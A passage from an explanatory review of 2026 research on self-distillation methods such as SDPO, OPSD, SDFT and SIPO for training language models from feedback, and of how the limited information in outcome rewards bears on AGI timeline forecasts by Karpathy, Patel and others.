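Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine LiveCodeBench problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. For each problem, SDPO started from the original model and updated the weights after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and a multi-turn version that kept the accumulated feedback in the prompt without updating the weights succeeded in 35.6%.

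| Method | Nine very hard problems | Nineteen hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |
| Repeated sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Feedback kept in the prompt | 35.6% | 68.4% |

SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which took it 321 attempts. At the start, the self-teacher could rarely solve these problems itself, and its accuracy was zero on 78% of them. It could still identify particular tokens as mistakes, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution.

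The samples are small, and the comparison includes only problems that at least one of the methods solved. The result is still direct evidence that a model can make lasting progress on a problem from an explanation of its failures, without any successful attempts. The model still learns more slowly than a person would, making 321 attempts at one problem.

The result is also relevant to whether to store lessons in the prompt or in the weights. In the multi-turn runs, the prompt reached its length limit after roughly a thousand attempts, so the oldest feedback had to be dropped. Weights have no such length limit. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of training to knowledge from earlier experience, which would otherwise have to stay in the prompt.

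### Other kinds of extra text

The self-teacher's context can include many things besides error messages, and the choice determines what the method can teach. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists options including instructions to be concise and the most common answer among the model's own attempts.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which gives the self-teacher a reference solution to the maths problem. The student made one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens, and the self-teacher, which stayed fixed at the starting weights, rescored it. GRPO made eight attempts at each problem, each up to about 16,000 tokens, so it could generate up to 125 times as much text per problem. The scores below are averages over three maths competitions.

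| Model | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

For the two larger models, OPSD's best scores were less than a point above GRPO's, which is very little for such small tests. OPSD did clearly better only with the smallest model. The set of problems also put GRPO at a disadvantage, because within 100 steps more than half of its batches contained no differences in reward and so produced no update. OPSD still needs much less generated text, but Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, find that it improves reasoning only under narrow conditions.

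OPSD also limits the influence of style by capping how much any one token can contribute to the loss. The self-teacher often differed from the student more on connecting words than on numbers and operators. Without the cap, performance fell during training.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used expert demonstrations instead. The self-teacher's prompt includes an example response to the question and an instruction to write its own. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 42% of examples without a demonstration and on all of them with one. In the 50 answers the researchers inspected, both the reasoning and the final tool call were sound.

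Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) then trained the model to do this without the demonstrations. The model learned three skills one after another and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary imitation of the demonstrations it lost each skill when it started on the next. SDFT also raised pass@k for every k up to 128. In the earlier experiments with outcome rewards, base models often overtook trained ones at high k, so the gain there is evidence that SDFT did more than make existing solutions more frequent. SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary imitation.

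Again, SDFT needed a capable model. On science questions, it did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…", though it had been given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this.

### Reflecting, retrying and keeping the result

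*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds written reflection. When an attempt goes badly, the model reads the feedback, writes down what to change, and tries again with this reflection in its prompt. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt. A policy gradient then reinforces attempts and reflections that led to high rewards, and a separate step trains the model to produce the successful second attempts from the original question alone. A memory of useful reflections carries over to later tasks during training, but the finished model does not need it.

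The largest gain was on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle for which the model received a list of possible actions but no rules. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached an average reward of 0.87 with the new method and 0.06 with ordinary GRPO training. For Olmo3-7B, the scores were 0.20 and 0.04. Gains were smaller, up to 11 points, on HotpotQA, where partly correct answers already earned partial rewards. GRPO had ten attempts per task, while the new method had five first attempts and five second attempts, plus the reflections.

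This procedure matches Karpathy's description of human learning more closely than SDPO does, because the model writes an explicit review. But its last step is cruder, because the model imitates the whole successful attempt, with equal weight on useful and useless tokens. The reflection mainly helps by producing successes to imitate, which matters most when a model almost never succeeds by itself. This fits the results, which were a very large gain on one puzzle where GRPO was stuck near zero and modest gains where it was not. A reflection that correctly identifies a rule of the game can also help with every later puzzle, whereas finding a trick unique to one maths problem doesn't help with others.

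### Expert corrections and the direction of the loss

A teacher can also be a person or an outside model whose probabilities the developer cannot inspect. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) adapts DAgger, an older method in which an expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached by itself. The adapted version, DistIL, needs only samples of what the expert would write next.

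They also found a flaw in the loss that SDPO starts from. KL divergence depends on which set of probabilities comes first, and SDPO puts the student's first, which is called reverse KL. A step that reduces reverse KL can make the student worse, even when the teacher is much better. Suppose a student can give an excellent, a mediocre or a bad answer, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows the effect of one small, idealised step with each loss.

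| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 85% | 1% | 14% | 0.855 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 6.5% | 70.7% | 22.8% | 0.418 |
| Student after a forward KL step | 9.0% | 71.3% | 19.7% | 0.447 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises the student for giving mediocre answers, because the teacher almost never gives them. Some of the probability taken from those answers goes to bad ones, even though the teacher gives bad answers less often than the student does. Forward KL, which takes the teacher as its first argument, moves the student towards a mixture of the two, so a small enough step always raises the expected reward if the teacher is better than the student.

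This proves that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. SDPO's more stable version used a symmetric measure between forward and reverse KL, which can fail in the same way. OPSD and SDFT already used forward KL in their main experiments because it worked better.

DistIL also uses later disagreements between the student and the self-teacher to adjust the probability of earlier decisions. Suppose the self-teacher agrees with a student's choice to try cases, but disagrees with almost everything the student writes afterwards. SDPO would correct each of the later tokens separately, while DistIL would also make the original choice less likely. The DistIL paper reports better results than SDPO, OPSD and GRPO in science, programming and hard maths, and less instability than SDPO in long runs. However, Thinking Machines found no practical benefit from including later disagreements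 when it distilled from a separate teacher.

### Where the information comes from

For a 5,000-token attempt, SDPO computes about half a million advantages from the model's own weights, the question, the attempt and the feedback. Only the feedback comes from outside, so by the data-processing inequality, the update cannot contain more new information about the task than the feedback does, however many advantages SDPO computes. A separate teacher can add information beyond the feedback because its weights hold knowledge that the student lacks.

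In the science and tool-use experiments, the feedback was one of the model's own successful attempts, so the only outside information was which attempts had passed. GRPO had that information too, but SDPO also used the model's existing knowledge to identify how the failed attempts differed from the successful one. The studies of people could not test reflection directly. These runs come close, because both methods trained the same models with the same kind of results and only SDPO reviewed the attempts. The review helped on seven of the ten combinations of model and task, but the typical gain was small.

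In the programming experiments, the model scored 42.6% after 60 steps when the self-teacher read only the model's own successful attempts, 39.9% when it read only the program's output, and 48.3% when it could use both. The output is most valuable when every attempt in a group has failed, because there is no success to learn from. Output that names the faulty line in an 80-line program can carry up to 6.3 bits, compared with at most one bit for a pass or fail.

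New facts are the clearest case. Shenfeld and colleagues made questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating the answers | 80% | 80% |
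| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, test whether the model can use a fact in a new way. The original model could not have guessed these facts, so the information must have come from the text. Outcome rewards would have taught the model almost nothing, because it had no correct answers to reinforce. But the model trained on questions and answers containing about five times as much text as the articles, rather than reading each article once.

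Learning new facts can also damage older skills. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with some ordinary chat, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-knowledge score to 41%. This partly answers Karpathy's complaint that agents don't retain what they are told, but it requires a separate round of training after each batch of new material.

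On familiar maths, the extra text matters much less than it seems to. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that students improved even when the self-teacher did not have the correct solution. On several benchmarks, a solution to a different problem worked better than the correct one. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) suggests this happens because any worked solution in the prompt can change the self-teacher's notation, structure and style, and therefore what the student learns.

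OPSD may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the reference solutions. The student wrote its attempts with Qwen3's reasoning mode off, while the self-teacher had it on. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) points out that the self-teacher therefore still has an advantage it can pass on when the reference solution is removed. As with random rewards, some of the improvement comes from bringing out abilities the model already had.

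Even new information is useful only if the student can apply it without seeing it again. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, extra information helps when the student can reconstruct it alone and does harm when the student has to take it for granted. For example, a division-by-zero error can teach a model to check denominators because the model can recognise the same danger in a new program, but the answer to one maths problem gives it nothing similar to look for in the next.

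## Where distilled reflection fails on long reasoning

SDPO, in which a model rescores its own attempts after reading feedback, made answers to science questions much shorter and usually more accurate. On maths problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, it also shortens answers, but accuracy often falls. Several groups reported this in 2026, and they partly disagree about the cause.

### A teacher with nothing to check

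Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how a model's reasoning changes when its prompt contains the solution. They chose 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted uses of ten words that usually signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

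| What the prompt contains | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and a solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and an answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Problem and the full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

In SDPO the teacher doesn't write anything, but its probabilities show the same preference. They differed from the student's far more than average at doubt words, and the gap was largest at "Hmm", where it was 6.8 times the average.

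A simplified example shows why this can do harm. Suppose a student finishes a long calculation and is right 60% of the time. It can't distinguish right results from wrong ones, so it makes sense to write "Wait" and check in both cases. A teacher with the answer in its prompt doesn't need to check a right result. Say it gives "Wait" a probability of 1% after a right result and 50% after a wrong one. The student must use one probability for both cases. Minimizing forward KL gives the ordinary average, about 21%, while minimizing reverse KL gives a geometric average, about 6%.

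If the student checked 60% of the time before training, and a check always repairs a wrong result, training lowers its accuracy from 84% to 68% with forward KL or 62% with reverse KL. The student has learned the teacher's confidence but does not have the answer that justified it. GRPO instead reinforces checking, because attempts in which a check repaired a mistake succeed more often.

### The effect on accuracy

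Kim and colleagues first tested this without reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 800 correct answers that the model had written unaided, and another copy to imitate 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in view. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0%, and the second 20.2%.

They then compared SDPO with GRPO on about 14,000 maths problems. GRPO raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with a teacher that saw the full solution lowered it by about 40%, and lowered the score on AMC 2023, an easier competition, by about 15%. Scores fell less when the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, GRPO roughly maintained the original score, while SDPO lowered it.

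To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO but gave the ten words a negative advantage even in successful attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the damage, but the test is imperfect because the penalty also applies where these words express no doubt. Instructing the teacher to express more uncertainty helped slightly but left most of the damage.

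They attribute SDPO's success elsewhere to the narrow range of the tasks. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the programming experiment tested models on their training problems. When they trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 maths problems, SDPO quickly did well on those problems, with answers as short as one-eighth the length. On new problems, the trained model did worse than the original, and the drop was larger with fewer training problems. Some of SDPO's original advantage may therefore come from dropping checks that only unfamiliar problems require.

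### Frozen and moving teachers

*Denser ≠ Better*, a July paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this. They also trained models on maths with SDPO and GRPO, and varied how the teacher's weights followed the student's.

| Training on maths | AIME score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| GRPO | 44.7% |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 56.4% |
| SDPO, teacher moves 5% of the way to the student at every step | 34.4% |
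| SDPO, teacher moves 40% of the way every ten steps | 55.0% |
| SDPO, student's weights replace the teacher's every ten steps | 57.5% |

With a frozen teacher, SDPO beat GRPO by almost 12 points. The findings probably differ partly because Wang and colleagues' standard version leaves the chain of thought out of the loss, so the teacher doesn't correct the reasoning that contains most of the doubt. Including the chain of thought made results worse for maths and science but better for tool use, where the reasoning is short. Their starting model was also much weaker at AIME than Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

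The fourth and fifth rows of the table isolate the effect of changing the teacher at every step. Ten 5% moves toward a fixed student cover about 40% of the distance, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The two teachers therefore track the student about equally closely, but the one that changes at every step scores 20 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fast-moving teacher copies the student's latest errors and habits, then reinforces them at every token. Kim and colleagues also found that a teacher with 5% updates did worse than a frozen one.

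A frozen teacher has the opposite problem, because its feedback goes out of date as the student improves. No single teacher update rate was best for every subject.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn, because an agent that learns on the job has to learn tasks in sequence. With a frozen teacher, SDPO's maths score fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% after the last, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With the 5% teacher, the model collapsed after the third subject. GRPO learned less at each stage but finished above the original model in every category.

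This is a serious problem for Karpathy's proposal, which depends on repeated distillation. A model trained with SDFT, a related method from Shenfeld and colleagues, retained three skills learned in sequence. But SDFT used expert demonstrations, so the outcome depends on the training data as well as the procedure.

### Which settings decide the result

In September, Li, Xue and colleagues published broader tests of OPSD, the version in which the teacher reads a reference solution, using models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the original setup, reasoning mode is off for the student and on for the teacher. With this mismatch, OPSD raised the average score of three Qwen3 models on four maths competitions from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, the average was still 55.4%, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode. With reasoning on for both,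 the average fell to 50.7%.

The content of the extra text mattered little. For Qwen3-1.7B, a teacher with the right final answers raised the score from 34.0% to 39.9%, while teachers with wrong answers raised it to 42.2% and 40.8%. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, right and wrong answers both lowered the score, from 63.5% to between 57% and 59%. Therefore, neither the gain nor the loss can have depended on learning the correct answers.

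Changing the loss did not fix the problem either. Qwen3-4B lost 30 points with reverse KL and 4 with forward KL, consistent with the example above, but several other models did better with reverse KL. The size of the initial disagreement between teacher and student also did not predict whether training would help.

The direct comparison with GRPO used the same maths problems in the same order for 50 steps:

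| Model | Before training | OPSD | GRPO | GPU-hours, OPSD | GPU-hours, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0.7 | 114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 1.1 | 172 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 2.2 | 280 |

OPSD matched GRPO on the smallest model with less than a hundredth of the computation, but it made the two larger models worse. GRPO barely changed the larger models in 50 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about longer runs. Still, it gives less reason to expect self-teaching to improve with model size, as SDPO did on programming. On maths, the models that started out stronger generally lost more from OPSD.

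### Weak models and flawed critiques

Self-distillation also fails with base models that have had little or no further training. When Li, Nijkamp and colleagues applied SDPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's performance quickly fell to near zero. Their own method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), trains the teacher to tell successful attempts from failed ones using the feedback. VPD delayed the collapse but still did worse than GRPO. The researchers suggest that a base model follows instructions too poorly to use feedback in its prompt.

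That can't be the whole explanation. Li, Xue and colleagues first trained the same base model to imitate worked solutions, which raised its maths score from 7.3% to 34.7%. OPSD then cut the score to 2.0%, and only 3% of the answers were still in the required format. The released Qwen3-4B, which had much more training, lost about four points under OPSD. A model may need well-established habits, as well as the ability to read feedback, to keep most of its score through this kind of training.

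SDPO also collapsed on difficult maths with Qwen3-8B, and VPD again only delayed the collapse. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues suspect that imprecise or mistaken critiques push the student towards wrong steps and reduce its exploration. They did not test this by varying the quality of the critiques. Their explanation is plausible because agents often misidentify why they failed, and self-distillation can spread one such mistake over every token of an attempt. A final result contains much less information than a critique, but it is seldom wrong on a maths problem with a reliable answer check.

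### Three ways to limit the teacher

The simplest fix is to train on fewer tokens. Li, Xue and colleagues found that training on the first 256 tokens of an attempt worked better than training on the last 256 of 1,024. Across five models, limiting attempts to 256 tokens turned an average drop of 1.0 point into a gain of 0.9. A more selective method would train only from the first error onward, leaving the sound steps before it alone. This would require a reliable way to find that error, but the teacher's probabilities give less guidance late in an attempt, where they differ less from the student's.

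Another fix is to apply self-distillation only to failed attempts. In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use GRPO for successful attempts and SDPO for failed ones. They argue that SDPO provides no useful signal on a successful attempt, because its teacher is prompted with a different successful attempt and so pushes the student from one good solution towards another. In their tests, using SDPO on failures alone kept most of its benefit, while using it on successes alone made the model worse. They also give less weight to tokens where the teacher is uncertain, because its uncertainty grew during training.

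With Qwen3-8B, the combined method averaged 77.4% on science questions and tool use within ten hours, compared with 74.0% for GRPO and 71.1% for SDPO. SDPO led GRPO by three points after one hour but trailed by 1.4 after five. In the original study, which used the same tasks and model, SDPO still led by just under two points after five hours. Its advantage over GRPO thus depends on when training stops and how well the GRPO run is set up. Li, Yang and colleagues didn't test long maths. In their experiments, the teacher's extra text was always a successful attempt from the same group, so the model still learned nothing from problems it never solved.

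The third repair cancels the teacher's overconfidence by comparing two teachers. In *SIPO* (2026), Yue, Zeng and colleagues rescore each attempt twice, once with the right answer in the prompt and once with a wrong answer that the model has produced. The extra credit for a token is based on

eₜ = log π(yₜ | right answer in the prompt) − log π(yₜ | wrong answer in the prompt)

Checking seems unnecessary whether the teacher is given the right answer or the wrong one. If "Wait" has a probability of 2% in both cases, eₜ is zero and the teacher has no effect on that token. If a token has a probability of 10% with the right answer and 40% with the wrong one, eₜ is about −1.4. SIPO limits eₜ to between −0.2 and 0.2, multiplies it by at most 0.5 and adds it to the group advantage. So a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.25 would have token advantages between −0.35 and −0.15. The final result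 still determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts how much each token contributes.

On maths, SIPO can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails, because it has the reference answer. These made up 20% to 30% of groups early in training. The table shows the average of six maths benchmarks for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% |
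| SDPO | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 57.3% |
| Contrasting teachers used only to rescale GRPO's advantages | 58.3% |
| SIPO | 59.4% |

Final results alone account for 16.5 points of SIPO's 18.6-point gain, and the teacher adds the other 2.1. That margin is small, and each score comes from a run's best checkpoint, but SIPO beat GRPO on all six benchmarks. It needed no extra attempts, only two more passes over text the model had already written. When Yue, Zeng and colleagues instead added an ordinary self-distillation loss to GRPO, the maths average dropped to 42.6%. The same combination worked well on science questions, which suggests that long reasoning caused the drop.

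For maths problems that need long reasoning, the evidence supports self-distillation as a small addition to outcome rewards, not a replacement. The gains are larger on science questions and programming. None of the experiments in this section used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. A larger model might write better critiques, or it might lose more useful doubt through self-distillation.

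### Reflections that are too alike

Another problem Karpathy described to Patel is that a model's reflections on the same text vary little. If someone asks a model to think about a chapter of a book, he said, the result looks reasonable, but ten such requests produce nearly the same reflection. Together, the samples cover very little of what someone could think about the chapter. He warned that a model trained on too much of its own text gets worse, so developers can't simply generate more reflections and expect more learning.

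Simple statistics support part of this. If n reflections have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten reflections with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25. An idea that occurs in 2% of reflections also has an 82% chance of being absent from a set of ten. If the model trains repeatedly on that set, the idea becomes rarer, and the next set is even less likely to include it.

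Some of the self-distillation experiments show variety shrinking in this way. Kim and colleagues measured the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SDPO reduced entropy from 0.38 to 0.25, while GRPO raised it slightly, to 0.40. Yue, Zeng and colleagues tested a variant of GRPO with added self-distillation on chemistry questions, using the student's current weights as the teacher. Entropy fell to zero, and the model did not improve.

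Other results count against a general rule that a model can't learn from its own text. GRPO also trains on the model's own text, but its answer check supplies new information with each batch. It raised the entropy of Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off from 0.10 to 0.29. Collapse doesn't always involve a loss of variety either, since Wang and colleagues saw entropy rise late in the runs with fast-moving teachers.

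A model's own critiques can also help. When Li, Nijkamp and colleagues had Qwen3-8B criticise its failed attempts at science questions, SDPO averaged 74.9%, about the same as the 74.4% it reached when the feedback was a successful attempt. VPD reached 78.1% with the model's own critiques. These critiques were of fresh attempts that a check had marked as failures, so each could explain something new. Karpathy's example is harder because the chapter stays the same and nothing outside the model tests what the model writes about it.

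## What researchers infer for AGI timelines

A shortage of information per episode delays AGI only if several other things are also true. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit however long the task is, so long tasks teach less per hour than short ones.
2. Developers won't find much richer feedback for long tasks.
3. Models can't learn what long projects require from pretraining and shorter tasks.
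4. Developers can't make up for the shortage by running more episodes.
5. A method that learns much more from each attempt is many years away.

Ord, Newman, Dwarkesh Patel and Karpathy all accept the first premise but rely on different further premises. Ord leaves the second premise open because he thinks clever ways of scoring partial success could make a difference. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he gives no date for AGI but concludes that progress on the benchmarks developers target may mean less than it once did, and that trends from the pretraining era may not continue.

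Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, relies most on the third. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, on his blog Second Thoughts, he considers splitting a month-long project into short tasks and training on those. He objects that an engineer who finishes one part of a project also understands the rest a little better, and that twenty such insights may change the whole plan. Those insights are lost if a separate agent does each part and then forgets it. He also allows that evolution may not have prepared people for month-long projects either, in which case AI could overtake us at them as it did at chess.

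Patel rejected the fourth premise for common tasks in his June 2026 essay on data. A company can train a skill very wastefully and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a model to prepare one kind of financial report cost $100 million and customers used the skill a billion times, the training would add ten cents to the cost of each use. Spreading the cost doesn't work for knowledge that only one employer needs, such as the history of its dealings with a client.

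In the same essay, Patel argued that larger models won't close the gap with people. He used a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a model that makes the best use of its computation has a parameter term 0.82 times as large as its data term. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error, and the model would need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel puts the human advantage in data efficiency at thousands to millions of times. This gap supports the need for a different learning method, but the formula describes pretraining, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards are the problem.

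### A project that takes a month

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 update steps. If each step had to wait for fresh attempts by the current model, and every attempt took a month, the run would last 10,400 months, or about 867 years. Making more attempts in parallel would supply more results each month but wouldn't shorten the wait. DeepSeek in fact generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each step, so its run needed only 650 rounds of attempts. At a month each, those would take 54 years.

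However, a model doesn't need as long as a person. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, which Karpathy said would have been a weekend project three months earlier. If a weekend means 16 hours of work, the agent was 32 times as fast. At that speed, a working month of 167 hours would take about five hours.

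Training can take fewer than 10,400 steps. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with about 8,000 episodes in each. Averaging over more attempts makes each update less noisy, so running more attempts in parallel can replace some of the steps, up to a point. The table assumes new attempts at every step.

| Length of one attempt | 10,400 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 867 years | 17 years |
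| One day | 28 years | 7 months |
| Five hours | 6 years | 6 weeks |

The cost is harder to reduce than the waiting time. Ord guessed that an agent writes a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If token use grows in proportion to task length, a month-long project would take about 110 million tokens, and 1.6 million such episodes would take about 180 trillion. By Patel's figures, leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens in total. A run like this would be very expensive, but a large company might be able to afford it.

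Developers could also stagger month-long attempts so that some finish every day, allowing daily updates. Making 10,400 updates would then take 28 years instead of 867. But each attempt would have started with weights that are a month old by the time it finishes, and Millidge says reinforcement learning on language models works poorly with even moderately outdated attempts.

A faster model doesn't shorten delays outside the model, such as the year before a customer decides whether to renew a contract. Patel, in *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, suggests collecting such results by having businesses hire an AI for a month's trial, get useful work from it, and send a report card to the developer. With 100,000 trials running at a time, the developer would receive as many results in four and a half years as R1-Zero's whole training run produced, and customers would pay for the attempts.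 Each project would get only one attempt, so GRPO would have no group of attempts to compare, but a critic could supply the baseline.

Scoring partial results would also help. Twenty daily checks in a month-long project can supply up to 20 bits, and the first arrives after a day. Newman's objection to splitting projects is weaker here because one agent can keep its notes for the whole month while a program scores each day's work. Daily scores would still miss a decision that looks good at the time but causes trouble three weeks later.

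The least settled part is how much depends on transfer from shorter tasks. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* notes that developers probably train on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and more of them fit in the same budget. If so, the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that some skill does carry over. Newman's experience is evidence against this. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, also on Second Thoughts, he compares the first version of Google Docs, which took about one person-year, with a log-analysis system that took about a hundred. He and two friends fixed problems in Google Docs as they arose, but for the log-analysis system he had to find single changes that would eliminate whole categories of faults across thousands of servers, and he thinks his earlier habits would often have got in the way. METR's tasks are too short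 to test whether models face the same difficulty.

The 867-year figure is therefore a worst case, in which every update waits for new attempts, nothing speeds those attempts up, no partial result is useful and nothing carries over from shorter work. Founding a company comes fairly close to this case, but most software projects don't.

### Karpathy's decade

Experienced researchers' forecasts may draw on unpublished results and on patterns they notice but can't easily explain. We can't yet check a forecast for 2035 as we can an experimental result, but we can see what reasons a forecaster gives and whether the forecast changes when those reasons do.

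When Patel asked Karpathy why AGI would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The remaining problems seemed tractable but difficult to him, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." He listed the problems that agents lack intelligence, can't handle enough kinds of input, use computers badly and don't remember what people tell them. He criticized outcome rewards later in the interview, and that criticism is at most one factor in his forecast. According to Fortune (2025), he called himself "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

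He also described an earlier case in which too little reward did hold up progress for years. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it couldn't learn. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a pretrained language model, which ended the shortage of rewards without a better way of learning from them.

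Within three months of the interview, Karpathy had changed his mind about agents. The Decoder reported him as saying that they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. By October 2026 he was saying that advanced AI could do in weeks what had taken some of the most experienced professionals years, though most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He gave no new date for AGI in these remarks, but they weaken his case for a decade, which rested partly on the weakness of agents. Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many others reversed their views in a similar way.

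### Patel's change of mind

Patel lengthened his timelines in 2025 mainly because of his experience using the models. On his blog, the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his own work, such as one that tidied up transcripts, and that this had "extended my timelines". He blamed the models' missing abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job. The one-bit argument came later and gave a reason why outcome rewards might not supply those abilities.

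Laboratories pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He then argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But his own point about spreading costs allows a third possibility, that a company prepares a model for one valuable job and uses it to solve the remaining problems.

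Patel accepted a version of that in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His forecast changed because progress in fields with checkable answers led him to think that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. After that, he expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

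Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel repeated his criticism that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he has given up the fifth premise, because he now expects automated researchers to find the missing methods quickly.

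His new forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics for outcome rewards to work well on it. Much of it is, since a program can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher. But when models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, which suggests that models' judgement about what to study is still weak. Research on learning from slow feedback may also be hard to speed up, because testing whether a new method lets an agent learn from a year-long project could mean waiting for one to end, however fast the researchers are.

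### Forecasts with other grounds

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also treats inefficient learning as temporary. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

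Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers can speed up progress enormously with a fixed supply of computation and real-world data. That claim is about the inputs to research, so it could be right even if every training episode supplied a thousand bits of information.

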